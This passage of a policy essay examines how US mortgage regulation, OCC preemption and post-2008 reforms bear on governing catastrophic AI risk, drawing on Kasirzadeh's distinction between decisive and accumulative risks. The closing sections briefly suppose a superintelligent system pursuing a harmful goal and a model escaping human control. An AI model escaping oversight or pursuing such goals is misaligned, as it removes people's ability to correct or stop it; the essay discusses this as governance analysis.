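The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to examine the causes of the crisis, found that the five largest investment banks had extraordinarily thin capital and borrowed much of their money overnight. Overnight lenders who suspect a firm is insolvent can refuse to lend again the next day, so the firm can fail before anyone knows how much it has lost. Many firms held similar securities and had contracts with one another, so one failure threatened the rest. According to the commission, officials thought the system had spread the risk of bad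 mortgages, but it had actually concentrated that risk.

The loan would have hurt the woman just as much if her lender had kept it and had plenty of capital. It endangered the financial system because of what other firms did with it, which nobody could have seen from her file.

### What state lending laws changed

The federal Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act of 1994 (HOEPA) restricted the terms of very expensive mortgages. Its price thresholds were so high that by 2005 it covered fewer than 1% of refinancing and home-improvement loans, even though about a quarter of all mortgages were subprime (high-priced loans, mostly to people with weak credit). North Carolina went further in 1999, banning early-repayment penalties on mortgages below $150,000 and lowering the threshold for stricter rules. For loans above that threshold, lenders had to consider whether the borrower could repay,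 and the law presumed that payments above half of a borrower's income were unaffordable.

By the end of 2007, 30 states and the District of Columbia had some form of anti-predatory lending law. In *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*, White, Reid and colleagues (2011) compared states to test whether these laws worked. They followed about 1.2 million mortgages made in 2002–2006 until the end of 2008, and adjusted for credit scores, house prices, unemployment and other influences on default.

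Loans in states with laws stronger than HOEPA were about 13% less likely to carry an early-repayment penalty, and 43% less likely if the borrower had a low credit score. The risk of falling 90 days behind on payments was about 25% lower. Eight states had merely copied HOEPA, several of them to stop their cities from passing stronger laws. Counting these eight as states with a law shrank the reduction to 4%.

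Overall, the laws did not reduce the riskiest adjustable-rate loans, such as those with payments so low that the debt could grow. In 1982, Congress had barred states from restricting many of these loans' terms. But among borrowers with low credit scores, these loans were 25% to 40% less common in states that required lenders to check whether borrowers could repay, or required borrowers to get counselling.

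The evidence on defaults is less secure than that on loan terms. When White and colleagues compared only postcodes within five miles of a state border, where housing and job markets should be similar on both sides, the effect on defaults was much weaker. The national figure may partly reflect other differences between states. But the border sample leaves out the main housing markets of California, Florida, Arizona and Nevada, where subprime lending was heaviest.

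### When national banks became exempt

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, exempted them and their subsidiaries from most of these state laws in early 2004. Independent mortgage companies still had to obey the laws, so researchers could compare the two groups of lenders.

Ding, Quercia and colleagues (2010), in *The Preemption Effect*, examined about 1.1 million subprime and similar loans that lenders had made from 2002 to 2006 and sold to private investors. They measured the odds that a borrower fell 90 days behind, relative to the odds for national banks' loans in states without strong laws. They then calculated

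preemption effect = (national banks' odds ratio after 2004 / before) ÷ (independent lenders' odds ratio after 2004 / before)

Dividing by the independent lenders' figure is meant to remove changes that affected the whole market. For fixed-rate refinancing in states with strong laws, the national banks' odds ratio rose 32%, from 0.65 to about 0.86. The preemption effect was 1.20, which implies that the independent lenders' ratio rose about 10%. For adjustable-rate refinancing, the effect was close to 1, and for home purchases, national banks did no worse than the market. State laws were generally strictest on refinancing, so an exemption should have mattered most there.

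However, the pattern is uncertain. In the published version of the research, *The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012), the results are most robust for adjustable-rate refinancing, where the earlier report had found almost nothing. Both versions find that exempt loans became relatively riskier, but we should not put much weight on the figure of 20%.

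Preemption may also have changed the comparison group. *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2016) found that national banks used more early-repayment penalties once they were exempt from the state laws. Where these banks had a large market share, their competitors responded by adding other risky features that the state laws did not restrict, such as interest-only payments. If preemption made the independent lenders' loans worse too, dividing by their figure understates the effect of preemption.

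### Local booms and busts

More defaults on some loans need not endanger the wider economy. Di Maggio and Kermani (2016), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, looked for effects on whole counties. They combined three comparisons of lending: before and after 2004, between states with and without strong laws, and between counties where national banks had made a large or small share of home loans in 2003. The example below illustrates this method with invented growth rates for lending after 2004.

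| | Counties with many national banks | Counties with few | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with strong laws | 30% | 22% | +8 points |
| States without them | 17% | 20% | −3 points |

The second row shows what would probably have happened without preemption, because the banks in it had no state law to escape. The estimated effect is therefore 8 − (−3) = 11 points. The first row alone would have given only 8, because other lenders were growing faster than national banks for unrelated reasons.

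Preemption raised annual lending by 11% to 15% in the tenth of counties with the most national-bank lending, compared with the tenth that had the least. A 10% increase in lending added about 3.3 percentage points a year to house-price growth, and about 2% to employment in businesses such as shops and restaurants. In the bust that followed, lending, house prices and jobs fell more in the affected counties. The counties had followed similar trends before 2004, and preemption had no significant effect in states without strong laws. The effects on lending and house prices also appeared in neighbourhoods close to state borders.

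Di Maggio and Kermani acknowledge that their evidence on the bust is weaker, because no rule changed then. They also estimate that easier credit for riskier borrowers explains 17% to 30% of the national boom and bust in house prices. That calculation treats the entire rise in subprime lending as an increase in supply, so it covers the effect of all the easier credit, only part of which was caused by preemption.

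Still, this is good evidence that rules protecting individual borrowers can restrain a wider risk. It is also relevant to proposals to override state AI laws. The OCC removed the states' limits without imposing equally strict ones, and some banks switched to national charters afterwards. Ding and colleagues recommend a federal minimum that states can exceed.

### What the older safeguards missed

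Lenders had been subject to federal disclosure rules and bans on discrimination in mortgage lending since 1968. These rules did not prevent the crisis, partly because they addressed different problems. An adverse action notice explains a refusal, but the dangerous loans had been approved. The woman with the leaking roof got the loan she asked for, so she had no refusal to question. The FCRA would have let her correct an error in her credit file, but the file might have been accurate.

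Fair-lending law came closer, because the worst loans were unevenly spread. White and colleagues found that early-repayment penalties were more common in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, even after their adjustments. But a lender that approves 90% of men and 90% of women for loans that half of them cannot repay has an impact ratio of 1.0, even though the loans are dangerous.

The rules that seem to have worked banned a harmful loan term or stopped lenders from making certain loans without checking that the borrower could afford them. They did not depend on the borrower understanding the loan or disputing a decision. These rules protect borrowers but are not individual-decision safeguards in the sense used here, so their success is not evidence that explanations or appeals would have had the same effect.

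The studies cannot show that disclosure was useless. Federal disclosure rules applied in every state, so comparing states does not reveal what would have happened without them. White and colleagues also put counselling and ability-to-repay requirements in the same category. Counselling works by informing the borrower, so some of the benefit may have come from better-informed borrowers.

Lenders can get around a ban by switching to something it does not mention, as the independent mortgage companies did. A duty to check that the borrower can repay is harder to avoid, because it applies whatever the loan is called. Similarly, an AI law that lists forbidden capabilities may miss a new one. A duty to show that a model is safe enough to release would cover the new capability, provided that someone can judge the evidence.

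### Powers that nobody used

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is the most difficult case for the claim that safeguards for individual decisions help to govern catastrophic risk. It wrote the rules on credit discrimination and disclosure and supervised large banking groups. It also had broad authority under the Home Ownership and Equity Protection Act to restrict abusive mortgages priced below the law's thresholds, but did not use it until 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the Federal Reserve's failure to set prudent mortgage standards the prime example of officials ignoring warnings.

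The Securities and Exchange Commission could also have made the big investment banks hold more capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could have restrained Citigroup, but neither did. The inquiry blamed a widespread faith that markets would correct themselves, pressure from a wealthy industry, and a system that let firms choose their regulator. The Federal Reserve had gained relevant powers and experience from decades of work on consumer credit, but that work had not given it a strong reason to use them.

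Individual complaints did provide some warning. The commission lists widespread reports of predatory lending among the signs that officials ignored or discounted. This partly supports the idea that paying attention to individual harms can reveal a larger danger, but officials did not act on the warning in time.

According to an encyclopedia article, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, some of the commission's members dissented, rejecting the conclusion that stricter rules and more aggressive supervisors would have avoided the crisis. They listed ten causes, including a credit bubble, firms' heavy exposure to the same risks, and panic. On this view, risky mortgages contributed to the crisis, but better mortgage rules alone might not have been enough to prevent it.

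### What governments added afterwards

Reforms after the crisis dealt with parts of the problem that no borrower could have raised in a complaint. Higher capital requirements help a firm absorb losses, whatever their cause. In the earlier example, a firm with capital equal to 8% of its assets would have survived the loss of 3.75%, even if its managers and regulators had misjudged the mortgages. This protection resembles the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues want for AI, because it does not require anyone to predict which product will fail.

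Capital requirements based on past losses can still be too low if the past was unusually calm. Supervisors therefore run stress tests, in which they describe a severe recession and estimate how much each large bank would lose in it. Using the same recession for every bank shows whether they would all get into trouble together, which an examiner could not learn from one bank's loan files.

American International Group (AIG), an insurer with large bets on mortgages, nearly collapsed in September 2008. A month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out how Lehman's derivatives contracts exposed other firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to fill the gaps between regulators. The council brings the main regulators together to look for such risks and can place a large non-bank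 firm under Federal Reserve supervision.

The same Act created the CFPB, for a different reason. Bank regulators had treated consumer protection as secondary to keeping banks sound, and a loan with high fees can look good for a bank until the borrower defaults. The OCC also relied on fees from the banks it supervised, so it had a reason to attract and keep them. An agency whose main job was consumer protection would have neither problem. But the CFPB was an easier target for opponents, as its later treatment of credit-bureau complaints shows.

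Dodd-Frank also generally required mortgage lenders to check that borrowers could repay, a rule that several states had tried first. This rule drew on earlier borrower protections, but the stress tests and capital rules came from bank supervision. Congress passed new consumer protections and new controls on systemic risk in a single statute, so it evidently did not need to finish one before starting the other, although few legislatures get the political momentum that follows a financial crisis.

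### Catastrophes that build up and catastrophes that strike at once

Whether any of this applies to AI depends on how an AI catastrophe would happen. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. Decisive risks involve an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by an unstoppable superintelligent system pursuing a harmful goal. Accumulative risks come from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. The distinction can also apply to catastrophes short of extinction.

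Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices have become tools for cyberattacks, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven attack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response.

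The mortgage crisis followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Bad loans accumulated for years, firms became fragile, and the failure of Lehman Brothers helped turn the losses into a panic. For risks that build up this way, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators track systemic risk. Agencies that deal with credit, hiring and privacy could belong to such a network, which is the most plausible way for safeguards on individual decisions to help govern catastrophic risk.

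The mortgage record shows that the plan needs someone responsible for sharing information and someone with the authority to act on it. Before 2008, many US bodies already watched different parts of finance, but they failed to combine what they knew.

The second difficulty is that counts of individual harms can fall while the danger grows. Di Maggio and Kermani found that delinquencies in the counties most affected by preemption were about 30% lower during the boom and about 30% higher during the bust. Suppose that 100 borrowers cannot afford their payments. While house prices are rising, 80 refinance or sell and only 20 default. When prices fall, all 100 default. A regulator in 2005 could have seen the problem by comparing payments with incomes, but not by counting defaults. A low number of reported AI incidents could be just as misleading if people are quietly working around unreliable systems.

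Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need ways to tell when accumulating disruptions become critical, and proposes computer simulations to study how the disruptions interact. The 2040 scenario shows that such a collapse is conceivable, but gives no probability for it. It also ends with an attack that would be a catastrophe even in a healthy society. Monitoring social harms might help the world recover from such an attack, but somebody would still have to prevent the attack itself.

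The comparison with mortgages fits decisive risks much less well. A model might escape human control before anyone had suffered a smaller harm from the same cause. Researchers could reconstruct the mortgage crisis from monthly records of millions of loans, but a decisive risk might leave no such records. No regulator could require enough capital to absorb a permanent loss of human control. For these risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised measures modelled on the control of nuclear weapons, which mortgage regulation does little to prepare an agency to carry out. They include international monitoring of advanced AI development and strict rules on how developers proceed.
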